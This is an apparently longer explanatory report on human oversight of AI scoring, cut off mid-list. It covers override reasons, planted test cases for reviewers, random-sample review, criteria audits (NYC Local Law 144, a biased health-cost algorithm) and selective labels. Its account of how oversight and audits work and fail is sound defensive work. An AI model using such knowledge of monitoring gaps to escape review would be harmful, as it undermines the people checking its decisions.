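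Suppose a reader proposes funding application A. An evaluative tool would list the lack of any treatment for the disease as evidence for funding and the missing patient registry as evidence against. The reader could then see that the application failed because of the registry, and might object that every neglected disease has this problem. But a tool built on the rubric would give no evidence about whether anyone else would pay for the project, because the rubric doesn't cover that. Readers therefore need a way to add their own evidence. If several of them keep adding the same kind, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

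Miller also warns against designs that suppress intuition, because experts often use it to find promising options before checking them carefully. A reader should be able to record that an application seems better than its score, even if they can't yet explain why.

### Recording the reason for an override

Hospital software shows doctors warnings, for example about drug interactions, and often asks for a reason when they dismiss one, so hospitals have years of experience with override reasons. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than AI, but their criteria can also be wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a criterion error in an alert meant to identify hospital patients with suicidal thoughts. The alert relied on a bad proxy, diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list, when it should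 have used the reason for the current admission.

Researchers at Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, discovered the value of these reasons by accident. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a student researcher was reading the comments doctors had typed when they dismissed alerts, and some of them led to the discovery of five faulty alerts. The study that followed, *Cranky comments*, found malfunctions in 26% of all active rules in the system. The researchers had expected far fewer, and they describe 26% as a lower bound. They suggest that a hospital with little money could just search the comments for a list of irritable words.

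Reviewers may not give useful reasons even when the system lets them record some. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff could pick from a menu of eleven reasons. They picked no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which does not explain the override. They typed comments for less than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

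The foundation's menu should therefore be short, and each option should lead to a different response. "The system misread the application" indicates a prediction error, while "the rubric misses what matters here" and "the rubric gives this too much weight" indicate criterion errors. The form also needs a line of free text because readers will sometimes choose the wrong option.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a recorded reason should include the condition that would have reversed the decision. Without that condition, nobody can distinguish a considered decision from a rubber stamp. A reader might write, "I would fund A despite its 3 for feasibility, because nobody has built a registry for this disease. If one existed and the team had ignored it, I would agree with the 3." The foundation can test that note by finding other applications for diseases without a registry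 and checking whether readers object to their feasibility scores too.

Lumbroso uses the Virginia judges as an example of decisions made without recorded reasons. The state required written reasons for sentences outside its guidelines, but judges could comply with the guidelines whether they followed the risk tool's recommendation or ignored it. As a result, nobody could later examine why judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same score. Lumbroso does not claim that compulsory reasons would have narrowed that gap, because people can invent a justification for a decision they have already made. Written reasons can also become a formality when staff fill in a form that nobody checks.

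### Keeping attention on a long queue

Reviewers are likely to miss faults that appear rarely. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in half. Professional radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to missing rare targets.

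Airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they spotted the inserted threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

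The 88% measures how well screeners detected the inserted threats, and does not show that inserting them helped screeners find real ones. Laboratory evidence on that is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes missed rare targets as a particularly stubborn problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, though it also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read every scan.

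False alarms in radiology can lead to unnecessary tests. They do much less harm when readers are looking for bad criteria, because a mistaken note about the rubric takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time. The foundation could therefore reasonably begin each reading session with a handful of applications that the rubric is known to misjudge, and tell readers afterwards what was wrong with the scores.

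The planted cases have to look real. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of projected images and judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners may learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons. The foundation could avoid this by reusing real applications from past years, with the applicants' permission.

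A harder problem is that a planted case needs a right answer. People agree on what counts as a bomb, but a reader who accepts the rubric's low score for a planted application may have missed the fault or may sincerely think the rubric is right. Retraining that reader could punish an honest opinion. Planted cases are safer for measuring how often readers as a group notice a fault than for testing individual readers.

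### What the reviewer needs

A good form helps little if reviewers don't have time to fill it in. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops drew on a theory by Sterz and colleagues that overseers need control of their own attention and motivation to do the job properly, as well as knowledge and the power to intervene.

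The foundation can spare the time. If a first verdict and a short note add five minutes to each application, every reader spends about four extra hours on a pile of 50. Knowledge is harder to supply, because someone who has never worked on a neglected disease may not realise that a missing registry is normal. The foundation should make sure that some of the applications in each specialist's pile fall within their field.

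Readers also need the authority to change the result on the application they are reading, and a named person who has to answer their notes about the rubric. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not happen by default, so an organisation has to assign people to it explicitly, train them and make their responsibilities clear. These steps are especially important because the hiring and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. They might have done so if their employer had told them that finding faults in the guidelines was part of the job.

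The review process can unintentionally discourage disagreement. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, busy reviewers will agree more often, since people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes extra effort. To offset this, the foundation could also ask for reasons for a random sample of agreements, perhaps one in ten. It should also avoid judging reviewers by how often they match the AI or how fast they work, because either measure would reward those who never object.

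### From single notes to a changed criterion

Suppose the rubric marks down diseases without a registry, and this fault visibly distorts the scores of 50 (5%) of the 1,000 applications that people read. If readers notice the fault and write a note one time in five, the foundation gets ten notes from 20 readers.

Each reader sees two or three of the affected applications and writes half a note on average. If chance alone decides who notices what, about 12 readers will write nothing, six will write one note and two will write two or more. A reader who writes one note on 50 applications has good reason to treat it as an odd case, but someone who reads all ten notes together will see the same complaint about ten different diseases.

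The notes have to reach that person. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues) found that doctors often said they dismissed an alert because it was inaccurate, but that other users often couldn't see their reasons. Somebody also has to recognise that "no registry", "no baseline data" and "unfair to rare diseases" may be the same objection. A member of staff can do this for ten notes in an hour, but *Why do users override alerts?* covered 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and used a language model to summarise them.

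Ten notes are a reason to investigate the criterion, but they don't prove it wrong, because the readers may share a prejudice. The person who collects the notes should look for other applications with the same feature, including ones nobody complained about, and ask a few readers to judge those afresh. If the objection holds up, the next step is to draft a change to the criterion and see which past decisions it would have reversed.

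Planted applications can help to estimate the size of the problem. Suppose the foundation adds two with the registry fault to each reader's pile, 40 in all, and readers write notes on eight of them. Readers then notice the fault about 20% of the time, so ten notes on real applications suggest about 50 affected ones. The estimate is rough, because eight out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 35%, which would mean about 30 to 95 affected applications. It also leaves out the 9,000 applications that nobody read.

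### A project in which reviewers' corrections changed the rules

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026), a literature review on the heat that cities release, is an example of the whole process. The researchers used the language model Claude Opus to pick out relevant papers and extract information from 577 of them. In each paper, the model looked for how much heat people's activities released, how much this raised temperatures, and whether the warming led to still more heat, for instance from air conditioning. The researchers then checked the results alongside the full text, and could endorse, modify or reject each section and add a note.

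Of 959 such decisions, 627 (65%) were "modify" or "reject". Besides correcting those entries, the researchers revised the criteria. One reviewer noticed that the model had recorded a temperature effect for some papers on urban growth in general that had not isolated the effect of heat. The team then updated the model's instructions for later runs with criteria for when a paper's result counts as an effect of heat. Another check revealed that the form did not distinguish papers with their own heat estimates from papers that used someone else's, so the team added a required field. They also tightened the definition of evidence for feedback three times, and only 13 papers met the final version.

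Li and colleagues argue that if people inspect only outputs, the work grows with the number of papers and the process improves little. They treat a recurring error as a defect in the instructions. They also saved every version of the instructions with its results, so that they could find and reprocess the papers affected by an old rule.

Part of the 65% reflects the researchers' own change of mind rather than the model's errors, since their idea of valid evidence developed as they read, much like the criteria drift in the EvalGen study. The project also had advantages that a funder lacks. The people who found the faults had written the criteria and could change them the same day, and reprocessing an old paper harmed nobody, whereas a foundation can't take back last year's grants. The project shows that reviewers' corrections can reshape the criteria, but it had no comparison group to measure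 how much this improved the final review.

### Reviewers who could not see whether their notes mattered

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to read. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, saying what the assistant should have done differently, but these comments rarely led to anything.

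The researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week, when they turned the recurring themes into new instructions to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. They limited the changes because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before the comments affected students. But the tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether it helped, and they brought it up less and less in the weekly meetings.

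The researchers also added features to the tutors' software. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones. They had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private channels before the page existed. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher and the eighth rated it the same, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. They had used the new version for only about three weeks. With eight people and no control group, the study provides better evidence of the problems than of how well the remedies worked.

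The tutors' comments also contradicted one another. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Nobody had told the tutors how the assistant should behave, and several asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can show people where they disagree but cannot supply the standard, which somebody has to choose and take responsibility for.

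This limits what pooling can do. If five of the foundation's readers write that the rubric is too hard on risky projects and five write that it is too soft, adding up their notes doesn't settle how the rubric should treat risk. But the board can learn from the disagreement that it has left a choice about risk to whichever reader gets the application. The board should then make that choice and tell the readers what it decided, which would also show them that somebody reads their notes.

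### Which cases people should review

Organisations with too many cases to check often have people review only those the AI system flags as uncertain. This is a sensible way to find prediction errors but a poor way to find criterion errors, because a system's uncertainty usually concerns how well a case meets the existing criteria. Li and colleagues, for example, had their model rate its confidence by how clearly a paper's title and abstract satisfied the rules for inclusion. A model can apply a wrong rule with complete confidence. Application A clearly lacks a registry, so the scoring system gives it a 3 for feasibility under the rubric with high confidence.

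Suppose a different fault affects 5% of all 10,000 applications but only 1% of the 1,000 the system is least sure about, because it occurs mostly in clear-cut cases. Readers again write a note one time in five.

| Which applications people read | Number read | Affected by the fault | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| The ones the system is least sure about | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

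The random sample takes as much reading as the flagged cases and produces five times as many notes. Reading every application produces the most notes, but each of the 20 readers would have to read 500, which would take 250 hours at half an hour per application. If fatigue cut their rate of noticing the fault to one in 20, the 100 notes would fall to 25. The exact numbers depend on the invented 1%, but flagged cases will do worse than a random sample whenever the fault is less common among them than among applications in general.

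In Li and colleagues' project, checking only the model's less certain decisions would have missed 37 relevant papers. The model screened 3,035 records for relevance, and two reviewers independently checked the 262 it was less sure about. The model then reassessed the 2,497 records it had rejected with medium or high confidence, and this second pass, followed by human checks, recovered 25 relevant papers. People then examined a random sample of 150 of the remaining rejections. None were relevant, but nine of the 60 rejected with medium confidence were doubtful enough that the team reviewed the rest of the medium-confidence rejections and found 12 more relevant papers.

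None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant, so the true miss rate in that group was probably below about 4%. This is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't test the inclusion rules, because the reviewers judged the papers by those same rules. To test a criterion, people reviewing a random sample also have to ask whether a case that fails it should be rejected.

A foundation should review flagged cases to correct individual scores and a random sample to look for faults in the rubric, if it can afford both. If a fault affects 5% of applications and readers note it in one of every five affected applications they read, the foundation needs a random sample of about 300 applications for a 95% chance of getting at least one note, and about 630 for the same chance of getting at least three. If better forms and more time led readers to note the fault in half of the affected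 applications, a sample of about 250 would give the same chance of at least three notes.

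## What is a criteria audit, and how is one carried out?

In a criteria audit, someone deliberately looks for faults in the whole scoring scheme, using data that no single reader has, and checks whether the scheme still serves its purpose. Readers' notes, by contrast, depend on somebody happening to notice a fault while judging applications. Many organisations already test their AI systems in other ways, and people can easily mistake those tests for a criteria audit.

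### Three checks that a bad criterion can pass

An accuracy test compares a system's predictions with what happened in new cases. The American health care algorithm would have passed such a test despite its bad proxy, because it predicted patients' spending accurately. Several models can also be accurate for the same target. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) defines the set of accurate models as every model h with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, where L is the prediction error, h* is the best model and ε is a small margin. These models can differ considerably in how fair they are and how easy they are to understand.

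A compliance check establishes whether an organisation followed the required procedure. A funder that applies a bad rubric exactly as written will pass.

A bias audit, which compares how different groups fare, would have been badly misleading in the health care case, although it sounds closer to a criteria audit. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them for automatic enrolment. White patients were therefore about 63% as likely as Black patients to qualify. An auditor who looked only at these rates would have concluded that the algorithm was unfair to White patients. The real problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how sick people were.

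### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

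The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex and racial group, and in each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by that of the group with the highest share to get its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

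None of this tests whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would get impact ratios close to 1. The law allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

The audits are also unreliable measures of bias. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If these applicants all belonged to the group that would make the result look worst, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, 28% could be.

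Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two firms with the same software can reach different answers.

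They also have a reason to avoid an audit. The maximum fine for one violation is $547,500 a year, but a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The city agency responsible for the law has put little pressure on employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how it handled complaints. This may change, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency has generally become more aggressive. But even if every employer complied fully, the audits would not show whether the tools select for the right qualities.

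### Does the score measure the right thing?

These checks leave out what social scientists call construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is something that people can't observe directly, such as a patient's need or a teacher's effectiveness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to the study of fairness in AI, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that it still gets little attention from people who evaluate AI systems.

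Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity and treat each as a matter of degree. The table applies them to the invented foundation, which uses past grants and papers to measure a team's ability.

| Aspect | What the auditor asks | At the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Do teams that specialists respect score well? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Past grants reflect luck and omit skills such as running a trial in a rural clinic |
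| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Do specialists who know the teams' work rank them similarly? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else too closely? | Do the scores mostly track the wealth of the university? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the designers left out of it? | Do high-scoring teams finish their trials? |
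| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Do teams score higher after years of work on a disease? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do new teams stop applying? |

A test of predictive validity compares the health care algorithm's predicted spending with something outside the model, such as blood pressure. It is easy to confuse with an accuracy test, which compares predicted spending with actual spending.

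Agreement between two measures can be falsely reassuring if both have the same flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, and they would all miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, the foundation can't validate its rubric by comparing its scores with those of another funder that also rewards past grants.

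An auditor should also check that the measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a statistical model of teachers' effectiveness. The foundation could easily test reliability by having its AI system score the same applications twice.

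### How researchers found the fault in the health algorithm

The audit of the health care algorithm is the clearest example of an audit that found a wrong criterion. Researchers usually can't see inside commercial algorithms, but in this case a large academic hospital gave them the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was predicting, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for extra care, and doctors decided who else above the 55th percentile would get it.

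The researchers compared the scores with both health and spending. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on tests for diabetes, kidney failure and other illnesses. Yet the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year, and care for White patients $4,995.

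These results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm learned to predict this lower spending even though it did not use race as an input.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. Each predicted a different outcome.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
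|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models worked reasonably well, even for outcomes they had not been trained to predict, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last. The estimate that correcting the disparity would raise this share to 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at that threshold. This required knowing how sick people turned out to be, so a real model would probably raise the share by less.

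Human review had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have resulted in 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have resulted in 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* appeared in 2019, they were working on a better measure of health for a future version. The 84% reduction came from an experiment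 with the scores, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

### The audit step by step

The foundation can take a similar approach, starting with its purpose. The auditor asks each board member to write down, without looking at the rubric, what the foundation is for and which project they would most regret rejecting. Their answers may differ from one another or no longer match the rubric. Such differences can be reasonable. The health care programme, for example, aimed partly to reduce costs, so predicting costs was defensible until someone asked whether helping the sickest patients mattered more.

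Next, the auditor works out which criteria actually decide cases, because they may differ from the written ones. The foundation's rubric gives each criterion a weight of 20%, but a criterion on which nearly everyone gets the same score has little effect on the ranking. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for originality, 0.5 for method, 2 for feasibility, 1.5 for record and 1 for benefit, and that the five scores are uncorrelated. Each criterion's share of the variation in the totals is its squared standard deviation divided by the sum of all five squares. That is 4 ÷ 8.5, or 47%, for feasibility and 3% for method. The auditor should also look for criteria that nobody wrote down. One way is to rewrite some applications in plainer English without changing their content, and see whether the AI system scores them lower.

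The auditor then compares the scores with outcomes that the designers did not use to build the scores. For funded projects, the auditor could check whether the results changed how doctors treat the disease, and for rejected ones, whether another funder paid for them. If other funders backed most of the high scorers that the readers turned down but hardly any of the low scorers, the rubric is probably favouring work that doesn't need the foundation. The foundation can't observe the results of research that never happened, whereas the hospital had health records even for patients who had not enrolled.

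People should also judge a sample without seeing the scores. Reviewers often disagree with one another, so some disagreement with the rubric is normal, and the auditor should look for kinds of application where it is more common. Suppose readers compare 120 pairs of applications and choose the one they would rather fund. In half of the pairs, the lower-scoring application concerns a disease without a patient registry, and the gap in total scores is about the same in both halves. If readers agree with the rubric on only 27 of those 60 pairs but on 45 of the other 60, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The readers may still be wrong, but their disagreement points to a particular criterion.

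### Testing the weights and the threshold

Next, the auditor changes the weights to see which decisions flip. Suppose application C gets 8 for originality, 7 for method, 4 for feasibility, 7 for record and 8 for benefit. Application D gets 6, 7, 8, 8 and 6. With equal weights, C's total is 6.8 and D's is 7.0, so D just reaches the cutoff and C doesn't.

Let w be the weight on feasibility, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other four criteria. The totals are:

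- C = 4w + 30(1 − w)/4 = 7.5 − 3.5w
- D = 8w + 27(1 − w)/4 = 6.75 + 1.25w

They are equal when 0.75 = 4.75w, which gives a weight of about 15.8%.

| Weight on feasibility | Weight on each other criterion | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.5% | 6.45 | 7.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 6.80 | 7.00 |
| 15.8% | 21.1% | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| 10% | 22.5% | 7.15 | 6.88 |

A cut of little more than four percentage points therefore reverses the order of C and D. Application A would overtake B only if the weight on feasibility fell below about 7.7%. The ranking of A and B is fairly robust to this weight, but the ranking of C and D depends on a difference that the board would struggle to defend.

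The auditor should rerank all 10,000 applications for each set of weights, because changing the weights also changes the cutoff score. Suppose that reducing the weight on feasibility to 15% changes 80 of the 1,000 places, and 60 of the applications that gain a place are for research on diseases without a registry. The board would then know how this weight affects the selection when it sets it, though the test can't determine which weight is right.

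The threshold needs the same treatment. The auditor could compare the 100 extra projects that would get through if the readers took 1,100 applications with those already above the threshold. If the extra 100 are about as good as the last 100 to get through, the threshold is mostly a limit on reading time, and the foundation shouldn't treat it as a standard of quality.

### Asking the people affected and recording a decision

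People affected by a scoring scheme may quickly see a mistake that its designers missed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The benefit system measured income over a one-month period whose start depended on when a person applied. Someone paid a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so get less help, an error that a claimant would have spotted by looking at the two payslips.

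The foundation's auditor should ask applicants, including rejected ones, what the rubric misses. Applicants have an interest in criteria that favour them, so the auditor should treat their answers as leads to check against the data. Patients may have different complaints, for example that the benefit score counts longer survival but not pain.

Finally, the foundation records a decision to keep, change or drop each criterion, along with the reason. The record might look like this:

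| Criterion | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Readers and scores disagree no more for one kind of disease than another | Keep |
| Feasibility | It penalises diseases without a registry | Change it to reward a good plan for collecting data |
| Team's record | It follows the university's income more closely than the results of earlier projects | Drop it and test another measure of ability |
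| No criterion for whether others would pay | Other funders supported many of the top-scoring projects | Add one |

A decision to keep a criterion needs a reason too. Otherwise the next auditor can't tell whether anyone examined the criterion or just left it alone.

### Documenting a language model that acts as a judge

Researchers call a system like the foundation's an "LLM as a judge", meaning a language model that evaluates texts against stated criteria. People usually validate such a judge by checking whether its scores correlate with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity to these judges. Under that account, correlation with human scores covers only one aspect of validity.

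*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a more thorough form of documentation, with 45 questions on five cards covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final system and its evaluation. Many of the questions concern technical details, such as the model's version and the wording of its instructions. Others are closer to a criteria audit and require the developers to explain what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all.

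Chehbouni and colleagues recommend deciding what to evaluate before choosing the tool, so that the model's abilities don't determine the criteria. Developers should then run a small trial on both random and difficult cases. Starting with what the judge should never do can help, because people often find this easier to describe than good performance. The cards also include questions about whether the developers changed the criteria after testing the judge, and why they stopped refining it. The answers would give a later auditor some record of criteria drift.

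The cards draw on a review of existing research, and Chehbouni and colleagues did not test whether completing them leads to better judges. The people who build a judge also fill in its cards, so they may not notice if they left out a criterion. For the foundation, the cards would be most useful as preparation for an audit by someone else.

### When to carry out an audit

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for an audit, and it can catch gradual changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But an organisation can meet the deadline without learning much. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports under Local Law 144 for 2023, but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

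Other audits should follow particular events. The foundation has reason to audit its rubric when it replaces the AI model, when the mix of applications changes sharply, or when another funder enters its field. Notes from several readers about the same criterion should also prompt at least a partial audit. Event-based audits let the foundation respond faster than scheduled ones do, but only if somebody is watching for the events.

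The foundation could have each criterion expire after two years unless the board renews it on the basis of a new audit. A criterion that everyone forgot would then lapse instead of staying in use, and the burden would fall on the people who want to keep it. Local Law 144 similarly bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The foundation would need a fallback, such as having people read a random selection of applications until the board decides. Without one, staff will renew everything the day before the deadline.

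The foundation could sensibly combine a small annual check of outcomes and blind judgments, a full audit when a trigger occurs, and an expiry date in case neither happens. It should finish each audit before publishing the next call, so that applicants know which rubric applies.

### Who should do the audit

The people who wrote a rubric have an interest in finding that it works. The researchers who examined the health care algorithm took no money from its manufacturer and had no contact with the company until they had finished their analysis. Besides independence, they needed the hospital's data.

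Auditors under Local Law 144 often have neither advantage. The law bars them from having a financial stake in the company, but the employer still chooses the auditor. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the training data, according to *Null Compliance*. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns that auditors could become too close to the companies that hire them, or pick the data that gives the best results. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool, though employers may not have published the failures.

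The foundation could hire an outside auditor for a fixed fee and promise in advance to publish the findings. The auditor should choose the sample and write down the planned comparisons before seeing any results. Staff who know the applications still need to take part, because the auditor may not know the field. They can explain the data without deciding what the auditor looks at.

### The auditor's own assumptions

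Even an honest, well-informed auditor may start with the wrong idea of what the scores should measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the health care algorithm would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach reach the opposite conclusion and use the algorithm to illustrate several failures of validity.

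The two disagree largely because they start from different constructs. Cost is a reasonable measure of the use of care but a poor measure of need, so an auditor who defined the construct as use at the start could do everything else correctly and still pass the algorithm. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* guards against this with a question about whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs or outcomes, though someone still has to decide what counts as need.

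The measure an auditor uses to expose a bad proxy can have the same flaw. For example, the number of chronic conditions in a patient's records depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them. If Black patients had less access to doctors, they may have had more undiagnosed illnesses, and the true gap in health could have been larger than the study found. The researchers partly addressed this by also using laboratory results and blood pressure, which don't depend on a diagnosis, although patients still have to see someone to get tested. An auditor should use several measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. A language model's second opinion may add little if the model learned from the same records.

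Given this objection, an audit can't certify criteria as correct, but it can still expose them to scrutiny. The health care researchers had to choose a definition of health, and anyone who reads their study can dispute it. Before the audit, the choice to treat cost as need was built into an algorithm and went unexamined. The foundation could also ask two auditors from different backgrounds to each write down its purpose and a measure of success before they see the data. If a specialist in tropical medicine chooses lives saved and a patients' advocate chooses years free of pain, the board has to decide which it values more.

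## How can a process learn about the cases its scores exclude?

An auditor can find out what the foundation's funded projects achieved, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. To get evidence about the applications its scores exclude, the foundation has to read or fund some of them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When decision-makers see outcomes only for the cases they select, they face what researchers call the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives examples from lending, bail and hiring. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them.

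Because of selective labels, estimates that are too low can last indefinitely, while those that are too high tend to get corrected. Suppose the foundation backs any type of project with at least a 20% chance of success. Years ago it funded ten projects on diseases without a patient registry, and one succeeded. It now estimates their chance at 10% and rejects them all. If the true chance is 30%, ten projects would produce one success or none about 15% of the time, so the low estimate could easily be due to bad luck. But the foundation will never correct it, because it funds no more of these projects. If the early projects had been lucky instead, the foundation would have funded more, watched some fail and lowered its estimate.

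In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) call the extreme case censoring, in which a system rejects every member of a group in every period, even after engineers retrain it, and so never observes an outcome for any of them. The rejections may be correct. Some people without a credit history would default on a loan, but a lender that rejects all of them can't tell how many. About 26 million American consumers are in this position, unable to borrow without a credit history or to build one without borrowing.

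Censoring can start with bad records. In one of Chien and colleagues' examples, 70% of a group would succeed, but the records wrongly show 40% of those successes as failures. The apparent success rate is then 42%, so a model that accepts only cases with a better than even chance rejects the whole group. Censoring can also start when training data leave out a group's successes, when the population changes, or when an organisation tightens its threshold even once. A funder that becomes cautious in one bad year could therefore keep excluding a type of project long after its funding recovers.

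The usual accuracy checks can miss this problem. Chien and colleagues simulated a system whose initial data contained no successes from a group that made up 15% of the population, and the system never approved anyone from that group. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random success above a random failure. On the data the system had collected, its AUC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a system that started with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was only 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other system. The first test overrated the system because it included only people the system had chosen. The simulations show that censoring can occur despite a good accuracy score, though not how common it is in practice.

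### Giving low-scoring cases a chance

Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, named after one-armed bandits (slot machines). A gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that might pay better (exploration). *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared several solutions using American tax audits.

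The simplest is to accept a small random share, a method called epsilon-greedy. For each place:

- with probability ε, pick a case at random;
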